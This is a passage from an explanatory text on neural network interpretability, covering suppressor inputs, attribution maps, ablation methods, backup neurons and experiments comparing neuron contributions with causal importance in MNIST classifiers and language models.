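The score defines an input as important if it is linked to the class, so a map that shows the weights exactly loses points by design. The best-scoring maps, from PatternNet and PatternAttribution, barely resembled the individual images they were supposed to explain and mostly reflected the data set as a whole.

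### A version for nonlinear networks

A network with hidden layers has no single filter to convert, so *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which converts a local one. The method first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one image, as LIME does. It then calculates the covariance between each input and the linear model's output over the training images, giving more weight to images closer to the one being explained. A small constant in the divisor keeps the result stable.

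They illustrate it with two independent signals and a shared noise source:

- x₁ = s₁ + d
- x₂ = s₂ − d
- x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The network can classify the input by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. For s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets the same attribution as x₁. PatternLocal is supposed to give a map proportional to (1, 2, 0).

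The paper claims this result for a neighbourhood of any width, but its proof uses the covariances of the full data set. Giving nearby images more weight changes those covariances. If all three sources have a variance of 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the map is proportional to (7, 11, 2). The suppressor still gets some credit, though much less than in the gradient.

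The main test used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, each containing shapes from the game Tetris on a noisy background. In the simplest task, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right. In the second task, both shapes appear, and the class depends on whether their brightness has the same sign. In the third, the shapes vary in position and rotation. Each task has one version with independent noise in every pixel and another with smoothed noise, which makes nearby background pixels suppressors. The classifiers, which included a fully connected network with four hidden layers, all reached at least 90% accuracy.

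PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the second task, and on the third task when the noise was independent. When the noise was smoothed, two simple edge detectors matched or beat it. Edge detectors do not use the network, so a good score here shows that a map found the shape but does not show how the network recognised it.

A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions, where the network had to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far a map's marks would have to move to match the lesions, and what share of the marks fell outside them. Lower is better in every column:

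| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, entries above 0.9 | Share outside, whole map | Share outside, entries above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 96.9% | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89.4% | 53.8% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 95.6% | 100% |

PatternLocal has the smallest distance only when weaker entries are left out. Even then, integrated gradients puts more of its marks on the lesions on average, though its results vary widely from scan to scan. These figures don't support the paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. PatternLocal also had an advantage over several competitors because the researchers tuned each method's settings against the true shapes in a separate set of images, and those competitors had no settings to tune.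 Someone explaining a real classifier couldn't tune a method this way, because they wouldn't have the true shapes.

### Two meanings of importance

Researchers disagree about whether crediting a suppressor is a mistake. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that people who read "this input is important" assume a link between the input and the class, so a method should mark an input only if it is statistically associated with the class. Without this guarantee, they argue, a map can't support the conclusions people want to draw about a disease, or about whether a hiring model treats sex as a sign of ability, because the model might be using sex only to remove an irrelevant difference from another input. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark in a photograph acting purely as a suppressor could get a high score even though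 the network isn't using it as a shortcut to the class.

The opposing view is that a map should show what the network computes, and that the network does use the suppressor. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show what can go wrong when a method follows the data instead. They trained a linear model to predict deaths from four measurements, leaving out body mass index. A version of Shapley values that follows correlations in the data still gave body mass index credit, because it is correlated with the measurements the model used, while the version that follows the model gave it none. For a linear model, this second version is a product map with the average input as its baseline.

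Much of the dispute is about what it means to change x₂. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues note that in an example like the one above, the output doesn't depend on the noise. If the noise rises from 3 to 5 at its source, the inputs change from (4, 3) to (6, 5) and z stays at 1. But if someone edits only x₂, the inputs become (4, 5), z falls to −1 and the neuron favours the other class. The first change concerns the process that produces the images. A product map correctly describes the second, which concerns the network.

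The right choice therefore depends on the purpose, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue from two experiments. In the first, attributions that followed the model identified more effective changes for rejected loan applicants who wanted to lower the risk it assigned them. In the second, attributions that followed the data recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. Someone debugging a digit classifier usually needs attributions that follow the model, because they need to know about the suppressor, while someone using the classifier to learn how 3s differ from 8s is more likely to need attributions that follow the data.

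A missing link to the class doesn't prove that an input is a suppressor. If two inputs are each 1 or −1 at random and the class is their product, neither says anything about the class alone, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede this limit of checking inputs one at a time. (Their printed example uses the values 0 and 1, for which each input does carry some information by itself.)

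Looking at inputs together brings the suppressor problem back, as Martin and Haufe show with an example of a blood test. Glucose starts at a base of 85 and rises by 40 with diabetes and by 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast. A reading of 125 could mean diabetes and no breakfast, or 100 units of carbohydrate and no diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look like protection against diabetes. Martin and Haufe remove this effect with a causal diagram of how the data arose, but such a diagram is seldom available for the pixels of an image.

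Hidden neurons can also be suppressors, since each is an input to the next layer. If one neuron carries s + d and another carries d, the second may be causally important to the network's accuracy even though its activation contains no information about the class. The label check works the same way for hidden neurons, with activations in place of pixels.

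## Testing causal importance by removing a neuron

An experimenter can test whether a network depends on a neuron, including one that only cancels noise, by replacing the neuron's activation with another value. This is called ablation.

### Setting up the test

1. Choose the behaviour to measure, such as the logit of A, the margin of A over B, or accuracy.
2. Choose the inputs, which may be one image, all the images of one digit or a whole test set.
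3. Choose the replacement value.
4. Record the behaviour, replace the activation, rerun the later layers and record the behaviour again. The difference is the neuron's causal importance for that behaviour, those inputs and that replacement.
5. Repeat the test on randomly chosen neurons in the same layer to see how much damage any removal would do.

The behaviour being tested can be internal to the network rather than an output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, studied how a small language model continues numbered lists, and measured effects on one internal feature instead of on the predicted word. This revealed earlier features that respond to numbers and to rising sequences of numbers, which a search based on the predicted word had missed.

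Most of the disagreement among researchers is about the third step. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the main options:

| Ablation | What replaces the activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a data set |
| Resample | Its value on a randomly drawn input, with the effects averaged over many draws |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input that differs only in the respect being studied |
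| Optimal | The constant that disturbs the network's outputs least on average |

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that mean and resample ablation are different tests, because mean ablation averages the activations while resample ablation averages the effects. In the earlier example with a second hidden layer and a class score S, h1 is 1 on x and S is 2. Suppose h1 is 0 on half of the other images and 2 on the rest. Its average is 1, so mean ablation leaves S at 2. Resampling gives S = 0 half of the time and S = 10 the other half, so S averages 5.

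Zero is the easiest value to substitute for a neuron's activation, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently neutral for a component. Zero is at least an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron that is often off, but h2 never falls below 1, so zero is outside its normal range.

The effect of zeroing a neuron can even depend on how the network is written. A network that uses the flipped version of h2, which computes ReLU(6 − z2), produces the same logits as the original. Yet zeroing h2 lowers the logit of A by 3, while zeroing the flipped version raises it by 9. Mean ablation gives the same result in both networks, because the average flips along with the neuron.

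Neither setting a neuron's output to zero nor setting it to its mean always does less damage. In convolutional networks trained on small colour photographs, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did much less damage than using the mean. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this in general. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using the mean sometimes did less damage in the first hidden layer, and zeroing usually did less in the second.

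### When removal equals contribution

In the last hidden layer, each logit is a plain sum:

logit of c = h₁v₁c + h₂v₂c + … + hₙvₙc + bias

Neurons in the same layer don't feed each other, so setting neuron j to a new value r changes only one term, from hⱼvⱼc to r × vⱼc. The logit therefore changes by a known amount:

fall in the logit of c = (hⱼ − r) × vⱼc

With r = 0, the fall equals the neuron's contribution, hⱼvⱼc. The same holds for a margin between two classes, with the difference between the neuron's outgoing weights to those classes in place of vⱼc. Fixing a neuron at r has the same effect as deleting it and adding r × vⱼc to the bias of each output c.

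By the formula, the constant replacement that minimises the average squared change in a logit is the neuron's mean, and the one that minimises the average absolute change is its median. The median is 0 for any ReLU neuron that outputs 0 on more than half of the images, which may be one reason why zeroing sometimes does less damage than substituting the mean.

If r comes from another image, only the difference between the neuron's activations on the two images matters, not the size of the activation itself. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for redundant components. Swapping in one component's value from another input can flip an answer even when removing that component would not.

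### Equal contributions, unequal importance

On x, h1 and h2 each contribute 3 to the logit of A, and zeroing either one lowers that logit from 6 to 3. Their effects on the decision are completely different:

| Intervention on x | A | B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| h1 set to 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| h2 set to 0 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| h3 set to 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| h3 set to 0.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

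The logit of A depends on h2, and the margin depends on the logit of A, but the margin doesn't depend on h2 because h2 adds equally to both classes. Mueller warns that dependence often doesn't carry through such chains in neural networks. In his example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't save the hiker's life.

The last row is the earlier intervention on the silent neuron h3. It amounts to mean ablation if the average activation of h3 over the data set is 0.5, and it cuts the margin because h3, by staying silent on x, holds B down. (A lower average is more likely. At 0.1, the margin would fall only to 3.7.)

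Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that replacing a neuron's value can do. Deletion removes information the neuron carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so the later layers treat the input as a different one or as something unlike any training example. Setting h3 to 0.5 is partly spoofing, because h3 equals 0.5 for the image (1, 1, 0, 0), which the network assigns to B.

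To measure how much spoofing matters, they ablated components of GPT-2 small, a language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the optimal constant did only 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing, since the optimal constant gives the network no information about the input either.

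Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each input with a partner of the opposite class and define the dose of a replacement as:

dose = 2 × (midpoint of the two activations − replacement) / (activation on the partner − activation on the input)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two inputs, and −1 gives it the partner's value. With (1, 1, 0, 0) as the partner of x, zeroing gives each neuron in the small network a different dose:

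| Neuron | Activation on x | Activation on the partner | Dose from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| h2 | 1.5 | 1 | −5 |
| h3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Zeroing h1 is equivalent to replacing its activation with its value on the other image. Zeroing h2 changes its activation by far more than it differs between the two images, and zeroing h3 changes nothing. A ranking based on zeroing would therefore compare three interventions of very different strengths.

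### Backup neurons

Removing neurons one at a time can also miss an important neuron because another one does the same job. Take two neurons, p and q, and a score S, wired in either of two ways:

- **Redundant pair:** p and q are both 1, and S = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q).
- **Primary and backup:** p is 1, q = ReLU(1 − 2p), and S = p + q.

The first network behaves like the earlier saturation example from the DeepLIFT paper, with neurons instead of inputs. In the second network, q outputs 0 when p is at least 0.5 and outputs 1 when p is 0.

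| | Redundant pair | Primary and backup |
|---|---|---|
| S with nothing removed | 1 | 1 |
| S without p | 1 | 1 |
| S without q | 1 | 1 |
| S without either | 0 | 0 |
| Contributions of p and q | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values of p and q | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Removing one neuron at a time gives the same results in both networks and suggests that neither neuron matters, but removing both neurons together takes the score to zero. Mueller calls the first case overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough alone. The contributions don't reveal overdetermination either. In the second network, the contribution of p correctly describes what happened but doesn't predict the effect of removing p.

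Language models can also compensate for a removed component. GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John using "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed these heads and found that the margin of the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of a known group of backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

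Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components are already active before anything fails. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to a margin directly and also drives a later neuron that subtracts 1. Removing the first neuron lowers the margin by only 3, because the later neuron's subtraction disappears as well. They call the later neuron a counterweight. A contribution based on the slope through all routes already accounts for it, since 4 − 1 = 3, but doesn't account for a silent backup like q.

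To distinguish silent backups from counterweights, researchers gradually weakened the main signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false. A component that switches on after a loss should respond little at first and then sharply. Of 81 later components, 68 followed a roughly straight line, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence covers only two tasks, and the lines hold only up to a full swap, so silent backups may still exist elsewhere.

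### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle redundancy by testing each neuron with every possible subset of the others. The method removes all the neurons, then restores them one at a time. A neuron's credit is the gain in the behaviour when it is restored, averaged over every possible order. In the table, whichever neuron is restored first raises S from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of 1/2.

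Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, write the credit of neuron i among n neurons as:

φᵢ = (1/n) × sum over groups G without i of [V(G + i) − V(G)] / (number of groups of the same size as G)

Here V(G) is the network's performance when only the neurons in G are intact, and the groups in the count also exclude i. This is the only formula under which a neuron that never changes performance gets zero credit, interchangeable neurons get equal credit, and a neuron's credit for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its credits for each. All the neurons' credits add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every neuron removed.

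Equal credit is reasonable for the redundant pair but debatable for the primary neuron and its backup, because only p contributed on the actual input while q was inactive. The Shapley values reflect the effects each neuron could have in different versions of the network rather than its actual effect in this one.

Shapley values add no new information for a logit computed from the last hidden layer when removed neurons are set to zero, because restoring a neuron always adds the same contribution, whatever the order. They become useful for measuring effects on accuracy or for testing neurons in earlier layers, where neurons interact.

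Each additional neuron doubles the number of groups to test. The textbook's network with 15 hidden neurons has 32,768 possible groups, and testing them all on 10,000 images takes about 49 billion multiplications, because only the output layer has to be recalculated. With 80 neurons there are about 10²⁴ groups. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orderings of the neurons, skip groups so small that the network no longer works, and concentrate on neurons that might rank in the top 100. They applied this method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, replacing each removed filter's output with its mean, without retraining. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%.

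### Mozer and Smolensky's relevance

The idea of ranking units by the damage their removal would do dates back to at least 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky presented *Skeletonization* at NIPS. They wanted to find the units a network could do without and trim it to a simpler "skeleton". They saw several reasons not to judge a unit by the size of its outgoing weights. The effects of large weights may cancel, the units they feed may be saturated, and those units may themselves have little influence. A unit's activity may also hardly vary, in which case a bias could replace it.

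They defined the relevance of unit i as a difference in error over the training set:

relevance of i = error without i − error with i

Each unit was removed by setting its output to zero. A unit with constant activity could therefore score high, even though a bias term could replace it. Mean ablation, which replaces a unit's output with its average, would give such a unit a score of zero.

Measuring relevance exactly takes a pass through all the training patterns for every unit. To avoid this, Mozer and Smolensky imagined a dial, α, on each unit's output, so that the unit passes on αh instead of h. The unit works normally at α = 1 and is absent at α = 0. They then estimated the effect of turning the dial all the way down from the slope at its normal setting:

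relevance ≈ −(slope of the error with respect to α, at α = 1)

One backward pass gives this slope for every unit. Because α multiplies the activation h, the slope of the error with respect to α is h times its slope with respect to h. Their shortcut is therefore activation × gradient, the same product as a contribution, but with the error in place of a logit and the sign reversed. The slopes fluctuated during training, so their method averaged them over time, with a weight of 0.8 on the old estimate and 0.2 on the new slope.

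Their first test used a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The first input always matched the correct answer, so the network needed no other. The figures are averages over 100 training runs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| True relevance | 5.36 | Negligible | 0.06 | 0.00 |
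| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations in the data, so they make the second input look more than a third as important as the first. But removing the second input does almost no harm. It is the opposite of a suppressor, because it is informative about the class but the network does not need it.

The shortcut also picks out the first input, but its estimate is about 12 times too small, probably because training leaves the output unit saturated. The estimate is good enough to choose a unit to trim but not to predict how large the effect of trimming it will be.

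A second test showed that the choice of error matters. The network had four on/off inputs, and its output had to be on when the first two were both on, or when all four were off. One of its two hidden units learned the rule and the other learned the exception. According to Mozer and Smolensky, the rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 patterns:

| Error used for the estimate | Rule unit | Exception unit |
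|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference from the target | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| Squared difference from the target | 0.029 | 0.033 |

With squared error, the estimate ranks the exception unit above the rule unit. The slope of a squared error shrinks with the error, and the network always learned the exception last. Suppose 15 patterns each have an error of 0.01 and the exception has an error of 0.2. The slopes are then 0.02 for each of the 15 patterns and 0.4 for the exception, which outweighs the others' total of 0.3. With absolute error, every pattern has a slope of the same size. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained their networks on squared error but estimated relevance from absolute error. The problem comes from combining squared error with a slope, since actually removing the rule unit would produce large errors by either measure.

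### Estimating removal in large models

Researchers now use nearly the same shortcut on language models. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the correct answer's probability would drop if a neuron were zeroed by multiplying the neuron's activation by the slope of that probability. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the slope by the difference between a neuron's activations on two matched problems, which estimates the effect of swapping in the activation from the other problem.

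Both groups checked their rankings by intervening on the neurons. In Qwen3-8B, for example, Onami and colleagues zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons for a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 80% to under 1%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 75%. Because the test removed 5,529 neurons at once, it shows that the group matters, but not that each neuron's score is accurate.

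Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined individual estimates, mostly for attention heads. They took the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Most of the error came from the response of later layers, not from the curve of the component's own activation function.

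Their remedy adds a term for curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes:

estimated effect = slope × change + ½ × curvature × change²

A larger second term also suggests that the first is unreliable. On one task with Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5%.

The method assumes a smooth network, so it is poorly suited to small ReLU classifiers. A ReLU network has no curvature between the points where its units switch on or off. In the example with the score S, the correction therefore leaves the estimated fall from zeroing h1 at 8, with no sign of the error, although the true fall is 2. Recomputing the slope at each of ten equal steps gives an estimate of 2.4.

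The accuracy of the estimates also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. Even excluding the type of test where the methods disagreed most, the correlation was 0.95 in one model and only 0.10 in the other.

Exact removal needs one run per neuron per input. Qwen3-8B has about 1.1 million neurons by Onami and colleagues' count, so it would need that many runs for a single prompt. Zhang and Wang note that researchers therefore use estimates to shortlist components and then intervene directly only on those. An MNIST network with 80 hidden neurons needs only 80 runs per image, so there is little reason to use estimates in a classifier this small. Its last hidden layer doesn't need even those runs, because subtracting a neuron's contributions from the logits gives the new logits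 exactly.

### Removing a neuron or training without one

Ablation tests a finished network whose other weights had adapted to the missing part. A network trained without that part from the start may do much better. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compared the two using networks that label each position along a human chromosome by the population it came from. Tian removed the blocks of layers that let the network look further along the sequence, not single neurons:

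| Method | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the blocks from the trained network | 0.292 |
| Train a network without them from scratch | 0.018 |

The first loss is 16 times the second. The blocks also contained normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages over the entire sequence. These averages gave every position a summary of the whole chromosome, and removing the blocks took away some of that information. A network trained without the blocks learned to get the summary from its remaining normalisation layers.

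Tian confirmed the explanation on simulated chromosomes by changing only the normalisation. When its averages covered the whole sequence, removal lowered accuracy 9.1 to 9.8 times as much as retraining did. When the network had no such averages at test time, the ratio was 1.1 to 1.3. Most of the gap therefore comes from the whole-sequence averages, and a plain digit classifier may not show one as large.

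Removing a neuron from a trained network shows whether that network depends on it, while retraining without the neuron shows whether a network needs such a neuron to do the task. The result of retraining can also depend on whether the network starts small or is cut down from a larger one. Mozer and Smolensky trained networks to copy one of four inputs, chosen by two other inputs. Of the networks that started with four hidden units, 17% failed to learn the task. None failed when they started with eight hidden units and had four removed one at a time, with retraining after each removal.

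### Partial removal in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, offer a stricter definition of causal importance. They consider gradient estimates often too poor to rely on, and define importance by how far a part can be scaled down without changing the output. They apply it to pieces of weight matrices, but the idea carries over to neurons. Each part gets an importance g between 0 and 1, and an experimenter may multiply the part by any number m of the form:

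m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is anything from 0 to 1

A part with an importance of 0 can be scaled to any level, including zero, while a part with an importance of 1 must stay intact. The output must stay approximately the same for every combination of r values across the parts, so the definition covers partial removals as well as full ones. A separate penalty keeps the importances as low as possible, because assigning every part an importance of 1 would otherwise always satisfy the definition.

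For the redundant pair, the score stays at 1 only if the two multipliers add up to at least 1. The importances must therefore also add up to at least 1, which rules out calling both neurons unimportant. The split depends on the penalty. Penalising the squares of the importances favours 0.5 each, while penalising their square roots favours 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other.

Partial removal distinguishes the primary neuron from its backup. Halving the primary, p, lowers the score to 0.5, because the backup, q, doesn't switch on until p falls below half. The primary therefore needs an importance of 1, and the backup can have 0. These values match what each neuron did on the actual input, which neither single removals nor Shapley values showed.

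There are too many combinations to test, so the 2025 method samples them at random, which can miss rare failures. If ten redundant neurons fed the score instead of two, random multipliers between 0 and 1 would add up to less than 1 only about once in 3.6 million tries. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the combinations that do the most damage in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They have applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters.

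They also state that a ReLU neuron whose activation is zero has no causal effect on later layers. This is true of h3 on x under their definition, because any multiple of zero is zero. The importance of h3 for the margin appears only when an experimenter sets h3 to a value from another image.

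## What experiments show about contributions and importance

Finding the effect of removing a neuron requires rerunning the network, so researchers have looked for measures that predict this effect with less computation. Candidates include the neuron's weights, how strongly it prefers one class, and its contributions. Experiments have compared all three with the results of interventions, first in small classifiers and later in much larger networks.

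### Removing neurons from a 20-neuron layer

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU neurons, no biases and an accuracy of 94.6%. They silenced neurons by setting all their incoming weights to zero. In the first hidden layer, the results varied enormously:

| Neuron removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Effect on particular digits |
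|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s misread |
| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on 5s rose by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Errors on some 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | Errors mostly on 1s |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little damage |

Neuron 19's role is the easiest to describe, but removing it did about a quarter as much damage as removing neuron 12, which served many digits. Neurons 11, 13 and 18 mattered about as little as neuron 6.

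Meyes and colleagues then tried to predict how much damage removing a neuron would do, without removing it. They compared each neuron's incoming weights before and after training with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be larger than those in another. Removing the neurons whose weights had shifted the most usually did the most damage, and the pattern held across 400 neurons in 20 further networks. However, the test would detect almost no change if a neuron's weights spread out equally in both directions during training.

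Removing two neurons together often did more damage than the two single removals combined. Without neurons 12 and 19, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had still classified correctly when either one was removed alone. Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that both neurons represented the same features.

Accuracy can show this pattern even when the neurons aren't redundant, because a prediction changes only when the margin crosses zero. Suppose the score for the correct digit, 6, exceeds its rival's by 4, with two neurons contributing 3 each to that margin and the others contributing −2 in total. Removing either neuron leaves a margin of 1 and a correct answer, while removing both leaves −2 and an error. The two neurons could be responding to different strokes. Measuring the margin would show that neither is a backup for the other, because removing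 each alone lowers it by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6. If one were a backup, removing both would lower the margin by more than the sum of the two separate drops.

The training method also affects how much a network depends on a few neurons. In the MNIST experiments of *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. The effect was stronger with a penalty on the weights' absolute values than with one on their squares. Neurons that helped classify 4s also tended to help classify 9s, and the same was true of 3s and 8s.

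### Class selectivity

Many studies have treated a neuron that responds mainly to one class as an important one. In 2018, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* tested this idea with a selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of those two averages)

The selectivity index compares a neuron's highest average activation for any class with its average activation over the other classes. It is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A useful neuron can have a low index. For example, suppose a "not-a-0" detector outputs 0 for a 0 and 1 for every other digit. Its highest class average is 1 and its average over the other nine classes is 8/9, so its selectivity is only about 0.06, although it separates 0s from other digits perfectly.

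The experiment set each neuron to zero and compared the resulting rise in test error with the neuron's selectivity. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In an MNIST classifier the correlation was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. The paper concluded that studying highly selective neurons might give a misleading picture of how a network works.

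The MNIST figure should be read with some caution, because the classifier had 128 neurons in each of its two hidden layers. Removing any one of them probably has little effect in most cases, and noise in those small effects would pull the correlation towards zero even if selectivity mattered.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that most of the damage from removing a unit does not show in overall accuracy. They removed units from AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. The overall fall was small because it was averaged over all 365 classes. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50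 points.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but called it a good predictor of the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* describes the second relationship as weaker, with a correlation of about 0.22, and notes that many highly selective units were unimportant. The sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both drops, although rescaling a ReLU neuron would change this sum without changing either drop.

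Part of the disagreement comes from mixing layers. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained 50 MNIST networks per setting, all with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They recorded only whether each ReLU neuron was on or off and calculated how much knowing this reduced uncertainty about the digit. They then removed neurons cumulatively, starting with the least informative.

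When they ranked both layers together, removing the least informative neurons did more damage than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each ReLU layer separately, it usually did less. A pattern that reverses when groups are combined is called Simpson's paradox, and four invented neurons are enough to produce it:

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the digit | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
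| a | First | 0.1 | 5 |
| b | First | 0.2 | 6 |
| c | Second | 0.6 | 1 |
| d | Second | 0.7 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more, but across all four neurons the rank correlation between informativeness and importance is −0.6. In the real networks, first-layer neurons detected general features that individually carried little information about the digit, but the second layer depended on them. Second-layer neurons were more informative but also more redundant. This pattern was much less clear in networks with sigmoid neurons or batch normalisation. A selectivity ranking should therefore at least be limited to neurons in the same layer, and even then it needs checking.

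Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need selective neurons. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised average selectivity. In one CIFAR-10 network, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every case.

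These networks learned the task another way, so the results don't show that an ordinary network would still work without its selective neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) zeroed 26 neurons in an audio model that responded specifically to classical music and jazz. This changed how the model classified musical genres, while zeroing 26 random neurons had no effect. So selective neurons can matter as a group to a trained network, even if training could have produced a network without them.

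### Sorting 200 neurons and swapping their activations

A public interpretability challenge supplied a trained convolutional network that sorted MNIST images into two classes according to a secret rule. Contestants had to work out the rule and how the network applied it. One team began with the last hidden layer, which had 200 neurons. They subtracted each neuron's weight to class 0 from its weight to class 1 to find whether the neuron pushed the margin toward class 0 or class 1.

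Plotting the layer's activations on two principal components produced a V, with class 0 images near the corner and class 1 images along the two arms. The inputs that most activated each neuron resembled either a 1 or its negative, with ink and background swapped. The team concluded that the rule compares each image with one particular 1, assigning very similar or very dissimilar images to class 1 and those in between to class 0. This rule reproduced 96.2% of the network's classifications.

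The team sorted the neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing useful. The first two groups respond to opposite images, but both push the margin towards class 1. Someone looking only at the pictures might expect the two groups to oppose each other.

Their first removal test failed because setting the negative-1 detectors to zero pushed almost every image into class 1. These neurons lower the margin when they detect nothing, so the team instead replaced each activation with the neuron's lowest value over the data set. Removing the negative-1 detectors this way reduced performance to chance on images resembling the negative and had little effect on images resembling the 1. Removing the 1 detectors had the reverse pattern of effects.

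A stricter test swapped activations between images. If the sorting is right, many swaps should leave the network's answer alone:

| Neuron | Where its new activation came from |
|---|---|
| Useless | Any image |
| Detector that should be inactive | Another image on which it should be inactive |
| Detector that should be active | An image with nearly the same similarity score |

When the team made all these swaps at once, the network kept 93–94% of its original answers, as long as the similarity scores matched to within about 1%. Always answering class 1 would have matched only about half of them. If many of the 121 "useless" neurons had been important, giving them random activations would have changed far more answers.

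The swaps test the sorting as a whole, so a few weak neurons could be in the wrong group without changing the score much. They also don't show that the network needs all 48 of the neurons that detect a 1. This network had an unusually simple rule to learn, and the neurons of a classifier for all ten digits are unlikely to fall into such clear groups.

### Contributions in a large image classifier

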